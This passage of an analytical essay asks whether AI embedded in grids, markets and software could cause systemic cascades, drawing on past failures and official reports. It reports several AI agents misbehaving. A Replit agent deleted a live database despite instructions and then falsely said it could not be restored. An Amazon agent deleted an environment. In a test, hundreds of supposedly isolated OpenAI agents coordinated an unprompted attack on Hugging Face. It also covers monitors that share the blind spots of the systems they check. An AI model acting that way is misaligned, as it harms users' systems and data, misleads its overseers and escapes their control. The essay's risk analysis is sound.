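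Reconnection also has to be managed. If 1,500 MW returned all at once, the frequency and voltage would drop, much as Amazon's servers overwhelmed their manager when they all requested leases together. NERC therefore wants contracts with large customers to limit how fast they reconnect. A Texas law of June 2025 requires new sites of 75 MW or more to let the grid company disconnect them in an emergency. The 2024 incident showed that such sites should otherwise stay connected.

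These rules need not put the computers at risk. In most designs, batteries power the computers through a dip and then return them to the grid, but the counter kept the load off the grid. A site could allow more dips before staying off the grid, or reconnect automatically in stages. Its owner would lose some protection in the rare case where repeated dips come before a long outage.

### Hijacked appliances

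The grid events described so far were accidents. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, asked what might happen if someone deliberately switched on many hijacked appliances at once, such as air conditioners and heaters. Mirai had shown two years earlier that one operator could control hundreds of thousands of household devices. The researchers' scenario required no break-in at a power company, because customers' own demand would do the damage.

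In simulations on models of real grids, several kinds of sudden change in demand caused anything from local outages to large blackouts. In the most striking case, a 1 percent rise in demand on the Polish grid during its 2008 summer peak set off a cascade that cut off 86 percent of the load. The simulations also showed that someone could use such changes to raise the cost of running the grid, to the benefit of certain power companies.

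Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They argued that a cascade simulation has to include the protections that real grids use, such as relays and the automatic disconnection of some customers when the frequency falls. They added these to a model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, and tried stronger attacks than the Princeton group had. The simulated grid sometimes split into parts, and some customers lost power in a controlled way, but it withstood a wide variety of attacks without a general blackout.

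The second study is the better guide to how a well-run grid would behave, because real grids have protections. But the protections may not explain all of the difference between the results, since the studies also used different grids, and a grid at its summer peak has less spare capacity. Controlled disconnection also leaves many people without electricity, so even the reassuring result is an outage, though a smaller one. No one is known to have attacked a grid in this way.

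The Iberian blackout weakens the reassurance somewhat. Huang and colleagues assumed that protections work as designed and suit the threat, mainly a shortage of power or an overloaded line. Spain's automatic disconnection of customers did work as designed, but the grid still collapsed because the problem was voltage. Many relays at Spanish power stations also had settings that did not match the rules, and a simulation with correct settings would have left out this cause of the blackout.

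## Where AI now sits in infrastructure and how it changes each mechanism

Artificial intelligence played almost no part in the failures described so far. Cloudflare's bot detector used machine learning, but an oversized input file caused the outage, and the inverters and relays that switched off in Spain followed fixed settings. Companies are now putting AI into the same kinds of networks, where it could make each pattern of failure more or less likely.

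Much depends on what an AI system may do without human approval. An advisory system makes a forecast or recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. Other systems act on their own, sending the order or moving the valve. Companies can set up an AI agent, which takes actions through software tools with limited human direction at each step, to work either way.

Human approval can also become a formality. Suppose an agent proposes a change every minute and a careful review takes ten minutes. The company needs ten reviewers working without a break. If it has only two, either the queue grows or each review shrinks to two minutes. In the second case, the company still has a record of approval for every change.

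### Trading, grids, factories and software

Finance has the best figures. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 86 percent of 196 firms reported using AI, up from 75 percent in 2024. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the two years are hard to compare because the respondents and the questions changed, and most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives their answers about agents:

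| What the firms use | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Agents that support decisions under human control | 80% |
| Agents that act within set limits | 46% |
| Agents with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

The groups overlap because one firm can run several agents. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 percent of firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve decisions about customers, even counting planned uses. The 2024 survey also put full autonomy at 2 percent, but that was a share of AI uses, not of firms, so the matching figures do not show that the level of autonomy stayed the same.

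The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which sets out the views of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee on risks to the whole financial system, describes how high-frequency traders and some hedge funds use AI. These firms mostly build their own models, from decision trees to neural networks, to predict prices in markets with plenty of historical data. No technique clearly beat the others, and most firms ran their models as rules-based systems with a person involved. Strategies that ran almost without people were still experimental. They need far more data than price prediction does because they have to decide what to buy, how much and when, while adapting to other traders.

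In November 2026 JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still did not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. A person doesn't necessarily approve each trade, though. Ordinary programs were trading on their own long before the flash crash, and AI can supply the price prediction that such a program acts on. A trade based on a bad prediction can then reach the market in milliseconds, even if the firm classes the AI as only an aid.

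Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that 30 percent used AI agents, in some cases for trading-related work, and another 25 percent were testing them. The regulator wants controls that match what an agent is allowed to do and the harm it could cause, but it does not require a person to approve every action.

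Grid operators use AI mainly for forecasts and paperwork. In 2025 the operator of California's grid began testing Genie, a program that summarises reports of equipment outages for engineers. Battery owners give software more control. Tesla's Autobidder forecasts electricity prices, bids in the market and charges or discharges batteries without waiting for a person. One battery hardly affects a national grid, but many batteries running the same software could react together, as Germany's solar panels might have done if the grid's frequency had reached 50.2 Hz.

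Machine learning has controlled some industrial equipment directly for years. Google first used a program to advise its data centre operators on cooling, and in 2018 let it change the settings itself. Every five minutes the program chose the settings that it predicted would save the most energy, a local control system checked them against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. The Japanese company Yokogawa reported that in 2022 its program ran a distillation column in a chemical plant for 35 days, after which the plant's owner adopted it permanently. Both programs do one narrow job within fixed limits, so they are only loosely coupled to the rest of the facility.

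AI has the most freedom in software services, where agents write code, change settings and investigate faults. Microsoft sells an agent for its Azure cloud that diagnoses outages and can fix them, either on its own or after a person approves the fix. Operations and IT accounted for about 31 percent of the AI systems in the British survey.

### Feedback between trading programs that learn

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market of learning programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). A few informed traders know something about the value of an asset, others buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. The informed traders use Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps an estimate, Q, of the profit from each order size a in each market situation s. After every round it updates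 the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random.

When an informed trader buys heavily, it pushes up the price and reveals what it knows. Informed traders would all earn more if each held back, but each has an incentive to trade more than the others. The trading programs learned to hold back and earned more than they should have under competition, without communicating or being told to collude.

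Dou and colleagues found two routes to this result. In the first, the programs learn to punish one another. If the price suggests that someone has traded too heavily, they all trade heavily for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. The second needs no strategy, because bad luck affects the estimates for risky orders for longer than good luck does. Suppose that α is 0.1, and that an aggressive order has an estimate of 10 and a cautious one 9.5. A loss of 20 in one round lowers the first estimate to 7 (ignoring future profits), and the program may not try that order again for a long time. A lucky round would raise the estimate, but the program would then repeat the order and soon correct the error. Programs that learn in the same way therefore all become cautious together.

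The harm in this simulation is that prices carry less information. No crash occurs, and the programs need a very large number of rounds in a stable market to learn these habits, conditions that real markets seldom offer. But the simulation shows that programs can arrive at the same behaviour without exchanging messages, because they share a learning method.

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they might be expected to copy human panics. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by giving language models a task that other researchers had earlier given to finance professionals. In the task, an asset is worth either 100 or nothing. Each trader in turn gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time, sees the price, and may buy or sell.

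Suppose that earlier purchases have raised the price to 80, so the market puts the chance that the asset is worth 100 at 80 percent. A trader whose hint is bad should now estimate the chance as

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

A trader who values the asset at 63 should sell at 80, even if everyone else has bought. Individual models chose correctly in 61 to 97 percent of cases, and the professionals in 46 to 51 percent. The models mostly relied on their own hint and rarely followed the crowd, though Hansen and Lee could induce them to herd in versions of the task where herding was profitable.

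Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues found something similar in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025). In a type of laboratory market where human traders reliably produce bubbles, language models kept the price close to the asset's real value, whether all the traders were copies of one model or several models competed. The models' strategies also varied less than people's.

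These results are reassuring about imitation, the human weakness that drives a bank run, but less so about simultaneous selling. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate hint, but in a real market many firms would feed the same news into similar models. If all of them correctly read it as bad, they would sell at the same moment without copying each other. The low variety that Henning and colleagues observed would make this more likely. The FPC pointed to the same danger of correlated positions, especially where firms have borrowed heavily and have to sell. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, has noted that AI could also make portfolios less alike by letting investment managers tailor them to each client.

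The Bank is now running its own simulations with the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In Project Logos, AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter from one of the Bank's deputy governors to Parliament, explained that such work should identify the conditions under which agents herd, and might also test whether goals that take account of the public interest reduce herding. A simulation can reveal a mechanism, but its results depend on the number of agents, how much they have borrowed and how similar they are, and nobody yet has those numbers for a real market.

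### Models that make the same mistake

Using different products protects against a common cause of failure only if those products fail at different times. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models fail at different times. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

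When two models both missed a question on the first leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

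Buying from different companies helped less than one might hope. On the first leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. The researchers' equation puts the agreement rate at about 74 percent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, a shared company or design mattered more than accuracy. On both leaderboards, the best models, which careful firms are most likely to choose, were more alike in their errors.

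Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison, though, because question writers include plausible wrong answers, and students who know some of the subject also tend to choose the same ones. When nearly all models give the same "wrong" answer, the question itself is sometimes faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of the seven cases the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Such faulty questions were exceptional.

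Newer work still shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A firm that asks several models and follows the majority may therefore be paying for very little protection.

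Reliability engineers describe this in backup systems with a beta factor, the share of each part's failures that affects all the parts at once. Suppose a bank asks four models to judge a type of loan, each model is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the bank makes a bad decision only if all four are wrong.

| Share of failures that are common to all | Chance that all four models fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
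| 1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% |

If one failure in a hundred is shared, a joint failure is 11 times as likely as with independent models, and if half are shared, it is 500 times as likely. The studies above do not measure beta directly, since they consider only questions that both models got wrong, but their results make a value near zero hard to believe.

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect on job applicants. They had 20 language models compare 60 résumés with 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had unrelated preferences, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer picked a model at random to do the ranking, around 20 percent got none. Borrowers could face the same problem at banks. The FPC has the broader concern that a weakness shared by many banks' models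 could make them all misprice the same loans, as many lenders did before 2008.

### When a provider fails or changes a model

Companies that rent the same model share the service that runs it as well as the model's mistakes, much as Amazon's customers shared DynamoDB. On 11 December 2024 all of OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, failed or slowed down for more than four hours. OpenAI later explained that requests from a newly installed monitoring program had overloaded the systems that manage its largest groups of servers. Stored DNS answers hid the problem long enough for the installation to continue, and engineers then struggled to remove the program because they needed the overloaded systems to do so. AI did not cause the failure, but the outage affected every product that relied on OpenAI's models at the same time.

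A model can also keep running and behave badly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed poor decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI had released the update because its tests had gone well and a trial group of users had liked it, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. As at CrowdStrike, the formal checks did not cover the fault that mattered. This fault was harder to notice than a crashed computer because the model still worked but gave slightly worse advice.

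Providers retire models on purpose, too. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after users complained. A company whose procedures depend on the exact behaviour of one model has to retest them whenever that model is withdrawn.

The British survey shows how far finance depends on such suppliers. Outside companies provided 39 percent of the AI systems that firms reported and 53 percent of the most important ones. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of those relationships, and the three largest model providers accounted for 54 percent of model relationships. These are shares of contracts, not of work done, so they give only a rough idea of what would stop if one provider failed. Many firms called their cloud suppliers critical and hard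 to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. Only 24 percent had deep technical knowledge of the outside systems they used, compared with 77 percent for their own.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA now expects firms to keep a fallback and to know whether they rely on a single model. A fallback to a second model keeps a service running during an outage, but it helps less when the first model makes a mistake, because the second may well make the same one.

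### Agents that damaged live services

An agent that can change a live system can break whatever depends on that system. In the best-known case so far, a small one from July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create programs by describing them. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it.

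Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making any. These measures limit what the agent can do even if it ignores its instructions. Lemkin's written instruction to stop did not remove the agent's ability to delete data.

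In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed this account and blamed user error, saying that an employee had broader access permissions than they should have had and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only the service customers use to examine their costs, in one region in mainland China. Amazon has since added safeguards, including a mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

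Both accounts can be true, since excessive permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that people also delete things by mistake, and Cloudflare's clean-up task of February 2026 shows that ordinary automation does too. The important question is whether agents make such mistakes more often per change than engineers do, but neither side published the number of successful changes, which is needed to answer it.

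The following month the newspaper reported that Amazon had called a meeting of its engineers after a series of outages in its online store, and that an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that one, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal page. If so, the trouble came from an advisory use of AI, in which the mistake reached the live system through a person.

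None of these failures spread far, and AWS did not blame an agent for its much larger outage of October 2025.

### Speed and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

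These agents began acting together without being ordered to, unlike Mirai's devices, which carried out one operator's commands. The attack took days, much longer than Slammer, but it was a machine-speed event by the definition used here because the company that could have switched the agents off did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

AI may also shorten the time defenders have before an attack starts. Slammer's victims had six months to install a patch. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of AI-assisted attacks on critical national infrastructure within two years, and that its head, Richard Horne, said attackers could find and exploit flaws on a once unimaginable scale. If the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use shrinks to days or hours, software companies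 will have more reason to send repairs to everyone at once, which would weaken the staged releases they adopted after the CrowdStrike failure. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws first, so the FPC judged the overall effect uncertain.

### What authorities have concluded

In its April 2025 assessment, the FPC described possible dangers, including correlated trading and dependence on a few providers, but found little sign that they had arrived. It also warned that a trading model that earns more in turbulent markets might learn to cause turbulence without its managers intending or noticing it. The committee gave no example of a model that had done so.

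A year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected the charge in her letter of 1 April 2026, listing the Bank's surveys, guidance and meetings with firms. She said financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would pose a systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. The committee had a stronger case on suppliers, because the authorities have had rules since November 2024 for overseeing technology companies on which the financial system depends, but the Treasury had not yet placed any company under them when Breeden wrote.

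By November 2026 the FPC was more worried. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups, and that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat. It still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter. The feedback the committee found in markets that autumn came from an older source, hedge funds that had borrowed to buy French government bonds. The funds had to cut their positions, which probably helped to push up French interest rates.

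Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the committee, warned the same month that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. He did not ask for new rules. According to Legal 500's summary of his speech, he saw the problem as a familiar one, since firms have always had to delegate decisions to people whose aims differ from their own. The comparison helps with questions of responsibility, but it does not hold where thousands of agents are copies of one model, because a firm's human traders differ from one another.

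In its 2024 report on AI, the FSB identified four main weaknesses: reliance on a few suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. Its October 2025 follow-up dealt mainly with measurement and found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring, without common definitions or comparable data. In 2026 it drew up 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, including testing and incident management.

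For physical infrastructure, the main official text is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. One risk the document lists is drift, in which a model of an industrial process becomes less accurate over time. For example, a model that learned how a new pump behaves will misjudge it once the pump is worn. Another risk is that AI may lead staff or machines to bypass a safety procedure. The agencies advised operators not to let language models make safety decisions, to keep people responsible, and to send data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI a way in. This last measure would stop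 a mistaken or hijacked model from reaching the equipment directly. The document is guidance and does not estimate how often such failures have happened.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. They concluded that unreliable AI is more dangerous in agents because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. In their view, current methods make failures rarer, but not rare enough for many uses where mistakes have serious consequences. They also stressed that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Governments, they added, may have to act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late.

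The authorities agree most clearly on the gaps in their information. The FPC pointed out that firms use AI in many internal processes, so its effects may not show up in the market data and financial ratios that regulators usually watch. The British survey covers only the firms that took part, and they reported on themselves. In October 2026 the FCA said that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and to near misses. Amazon published its account of the December interruption only after a newspaper had written about it, and when someone catches an agent's mistake in time, there is usually no public record.

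## Whether past cascades show a systemic risk from embedded AI

Fixed rules and ordinary programs caused nearly all the damage in the best-known cascades. Writers on AI still cite these cascades, especially the flash crash, as examples of what could happen once companies build AI into trading, power and transport. The comparison is useful only if AI systems share the features that made the older systems fail.

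### The cases beside Vinge's picture

| | Embedded devices involved | Parts reacted to one another | Main damage took | Who could stop it | Recovery | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's digital Gaia | Yes, in every artifact | Yes, and people would game them | Constant swings, as in a market | He knew of no remedy | He did not say | He called it dangerous |
| Slammer, 2003 | No, database servers | Yes, by infection | 10 minutes | Nobody in time | Hours | Little, since it deleted nothing |
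| Flash crash, 2010 | No, trading servers | Yes, through prices | Under 5 minutes | Perhaps an automatic pause | About 15 minutes | Some traders' losses |
| Mirai's attack on Dyn, 2016 | Yes, cameras and routers | Yes, by infection and retries | Hours, after weeks of growth | Dyn's staff or the attacker | Same day | Devices open to reinfection |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Few | Only the affected businesses | 78 minutes | CrowdStrike, for machines not yet hit | More than 10 days | Billions of dollars in losses |
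| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Yes, relays and inverters | Yes, through voltage | About 90 seconds | Nobody by hand | About 16 hours | Economic losses, some reported deaths |
| Crypto liquidations, 2025 | No, exchange servers | Yes, through prices | Hours | Each exchange, for itself | Partial | Traders' positions gone |
| Amazon outage, 2025 | No, cloud servers | Yes, through timing and overload | 14.5 hours | Amazon's engineers | Same day | Lost business |

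The two best-known cases, the flash crash and CrowdStrike, mainly involved servers and personal computers. They are evidence about how fast failures can spread and about the risk of many machines running identical software, but not about embedded devices such as locks or thermostats.

Vinge's scenario requires embedded processors that both communicate over a network and change the physical world. Embedded processors were central in only two cases, and each met one of these conditions. Mirai's cameras and routers communicated over a network, but the damage was to websites. The Spanish relays and inverters changed the physical world without exchanging messages. An attacker who used hijacked heaters to bring down a grid would meet both conditions, but no one is known to have done this.

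None of these cases required a mind, so networks can fail at great speed without one. A relay in Spain, for example, only compared a voltage with a threshold. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closest to Digital Gaia, because AI agents carried it out together, but they ran on servers rather than embedded processors and fell far short of the superhuman being in Vinge's definition.

### From the cases to AI

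The argument that embedded AI poses a systemic risk has four premises:

1. AI will tie systems together more tightly.
2. AI components will tend to act alike.
3. They will act faster than people can correct them.
4. The harm could outlast the event.

A risk is systemic if trouble in one part can impair a whole system on which many people depend. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes failures that stay inside a group of interacting agents from those that affect the world around it. The agent that deleted a customer's database at Replit caused only a failure of the first kind. A blackout across two countries is systemic even if it lasts only a day, so the argument for systemic risk does not need the fourth premise, which is necessary only for the claim that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe.

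A large failure does not require all of the first three premises to hold. The computers running CrowdStrike's software failed in the same way without affecting one another, and the financial crisis of 2008 was slow. Each premise makes a large failure more likely, and evidence against one does not refute the others.

### Tighter connections

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains how networks change when AI takes over roles that people used to fill. The networks can be larger because software is easy to copy. AI systems can pass on information and act on it faster than people can. A general-purpose agent can also deal with many kinds of system, so it may have more connections than the person it replaces.

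Long chains of such systems can accumulate errors that look acceptable at each step. In one of the report's experiments, the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and researchers tested it on ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. It answered about 96 percent correctly at first and under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost at least 6 percent of the remaining correct answers. A newer model would probably lose less, but small losses add up over a long enough chain.

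Malicious content can spread in the same way. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of up to a million agents in which a single doctored image made one agent misbehave and pass the image on through routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew with the logarithm of the network's size. If each step doubled the number of affected agents, a network a thousand times larger would take about ten more steps.

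The simulated agents talked to one another constantly because the researchers set them up that way, but most AI in power stations and factories does not communicate this way. Google's cooling program worked within fixed limits, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA advises against giving an AI a way into the control network. Companies therefore choose how tightly AI connects systems. The first premise likely holds for office software and cloud services, where agents already have wide permissions, but is weaker for pumps and switches.

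### Similar behaviour

Companies build many products on a few large models, which were often trained on overlapping data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents belonging to different firms may therefore settle on similar strategies without collaborating. Beyond finance, it gives the example of systems that monitor online content, which could all adopt the same wrong view of what speech is allowed.

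The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is weaker support for this premise than it may seem. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) presents it as the human-designed counterpart of a crash among agents trained on the same public data. But the traders that day were not alike, and according to the official account the feedback loop depended on their differences, with one program responding to others' heavier trading by selling more.

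The CrowdStrike outage and the German solar panels are better evidence, because identical files or settings made separate machines fail or threaten to fail together. This can happen whatever the file contains, so it should also apply to copies of an AI model that receive the same input. In tests, even language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. However, these tests used exam questions, and firms give their agents different data, instructions and permissions, so the shared mistakes do not show that the agents would act together in a crisis.

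Dividing a group of agents into separate sections limits contagion between them, but not the damage from a fault in a model they all share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical monograph, calls this remaining damage the "systemic floor". Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents. Ten times a year, a fault in one agent spreads to all the agents connected to it, and once every ten years a fault in the shared model stops all 1,000.

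| | Agents stopped per year by contagion | Agents stopped per year by the shared model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One connected group | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 20 separate groups of 50 | 500 | 100 | 600 |

Separation removes 95 percent of the contagion but does not reduce the risk from the shared fault. To reduce that risk, the company must prevent the fault or use different models.

Similar behaviour is dangerous when many components make the same abrupt move or the same mistake, but it can also be useful. Germany's inverters still follow a common rule, but they now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises.

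### Speed, and the slow crisis of 2008

The fast parts in most of these cases were simple. A relay can trip in a fraction of a second, while a language model usually needs a second or more to answer, so replacing a relay with a language model would slow the reaction. AI adds speed mainly where it replaces a person who had to read an alert, think about it and give an order.

People may also need longer to understand what has gone wrong. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, pointed out that when nobody can follow how a system reaches its decisions, operators may not know what a near miss looks like, and so get few warnings before a serious failure. He also doubted that having a person approve each action would help much. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their identification equipment failed. Maas cites these incidents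 as a case of operators approving wrong requests out of habit.

A cascade can be severe without being fast. In the 2008 financial crisis, Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, and Congress passed a bank rescue on 3 October, after first voting it down. American unemployment reached 10 percent the following year and took about six more years to return to its pre-crisis level. None of the fast cascades in the table did comparable damage. Many firms held the same bad mortgages and owed one another money, so the crisis supports the premises about connection and similarity but counts against putting much weight on speed.

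Anyone who raises this objection still has to explain why fast cascades would be safe. Congress needed all 18 days it had to act. If AI systems one day make the loans and trade the debts, a crisis with the same causes could leave less time for a rescue. That is a reason to keep slow steps in the system, but it does not show that AI would cause such crises more often than bankers do.

### Harm that lasts

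In every case in the table except the crypto liquidations, the system recovered within minutes or days. This is good evidence that cascades do not easily become permanent. But restoring a system does not undo the harm. Spanish news reports linked several deaths to the blackout, including three members of one family in Galicia who apparently died from generator fumes.

Six recoveries are also weak evidence that permanent damage is rare. If 30 percent of such events did permanent damage, six in a row would still end in recovery about 12 percent of the time. A longer record is stronger evidence. If one event in a hundred did permanent damage, the chance of 300 recoveries in a row would be about 5 percent, and power grids around the world have recovered from far more blackouts than that. The objection is therefore strong on this point, at least for familiar kinds of failure.

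Past cascades are weaker evidence about failures that also disable whatever people use to recover. Spain and Portugal drew power from France and Morocco to recover from their blackout. When machines running CrowdStrike crashed, more than 99 percent of Windows computers kept working, so administrators could still look up instructions and order parts. In OpenAI's December 2024 outage, by contrast, engineers needed the overloaded systems to repair them. No cascade on record has disabled the sources of help everywhere at once, so the record cannot show how one would end.

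A run of recoveries can also make people careless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies an idea from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster to AI companies. Managers break a safety rule, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions, breaking the rule becomes normal. This explains how a clean record could mislead people, but it is not evidence that the next failure will be worse.

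*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the flash crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control over AI, though it notes that the crash caused no deaths or loss of human autonomy. Automated trading took years to spread, and the market then fell in minutes. The crash supports the claim that slow adoption can end in sudden failure, but it does not show people losing control for good, because exchanges cancelled the worst trades and regulators changed the rules within weeks.

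### The cases nobody hears about

Famous failures are a biased sample, because investigators write long reports about blackouts but not about the thousands of days when the same relays protected equipment properly. The table therefore cannot show how often automated systems fail, or whether they fail more often than the people they replaced.

Some failures also go unreported. The public learned of Amazon's December 2025 interruption from a newspaper, and NERC learned of the data centres' counters only by asking.

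Even a complete record of ordinary days could be misleading, because when the branching ratio is close to 1, rare, very large incidents cause most of the damage. The famous cases still show that particular mechanisms exist and how large their effects can be.

Until recently, there was little evidence from AI itself. *AI Accidents*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that companies had so far used AI mostly in lower-stakes settings such as ranking news and targeting advertisements. The absence of AI disasters up to then mainly reflected where AI was used, so it gave little assurance that AI would be safe in power stations.

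### AI as a safeguard

AI could also make cascades rarer. A program that monitors a whole grid might detect rising voltage and switch on equipment before an operator could. Cloudflare's automatic defences already stop attacks far larger than the one that overwhelmed Dyn. In laboratory markets, language models followed the crowd less than professional traders did. Portfolios could become less alike if investment managers used AI to tailor them to each client. Maas ended his paper by asking whether new AI systems might be more reliable monitors of other AI systems.

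His own argument gives a reason for caution because, like Perrow, he warned that safeguards can themselves cause trouble, as Amazon's health checks did. People may also take more risks because they trust the safeguard. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, still lists the questions of when AI amplifies failures and when protective AI makes them worse as needing research.

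The benefit of a monitor depends heavily on whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an AI system takes a harmful action in 1 percent of cases and the monitor misses one in ten of these. If the two fail independently, 0.1 percent of all actions are harmful and undetected. If the monitor shares the system's blind spot for half of the harmful actions, missing all of those and one in ten of the rest, the figure is 0.55 percent.

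That is still better than 1 percent. In this example, the monitor would make things worse only if people responded by giving the system much more freedom, or if its false alarms caused problems. AI could therefore increase or reduce the overall risk from cascades, and the older cases cannot show which, because none of them involved a capable AI defender on the grid or in the market.

### Accident, structure or intent

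Researchers disagree about what would cause an AI catastrophe, and so about how to prevent one. Maas saw the danger as one of accidents. He argued that AI systems meet all of Perrow's conditions for normal accidents, because they are opaque and often act quickly in large networks. Competition adds to the risk, as do organisations that value other things besides safety. He thought it plausible that many AI applications would prove even more accident-prone than nuclear power or aviation. Like Perrow's theory, this claim is hard to test, because a long safe record would not clearly count against it.

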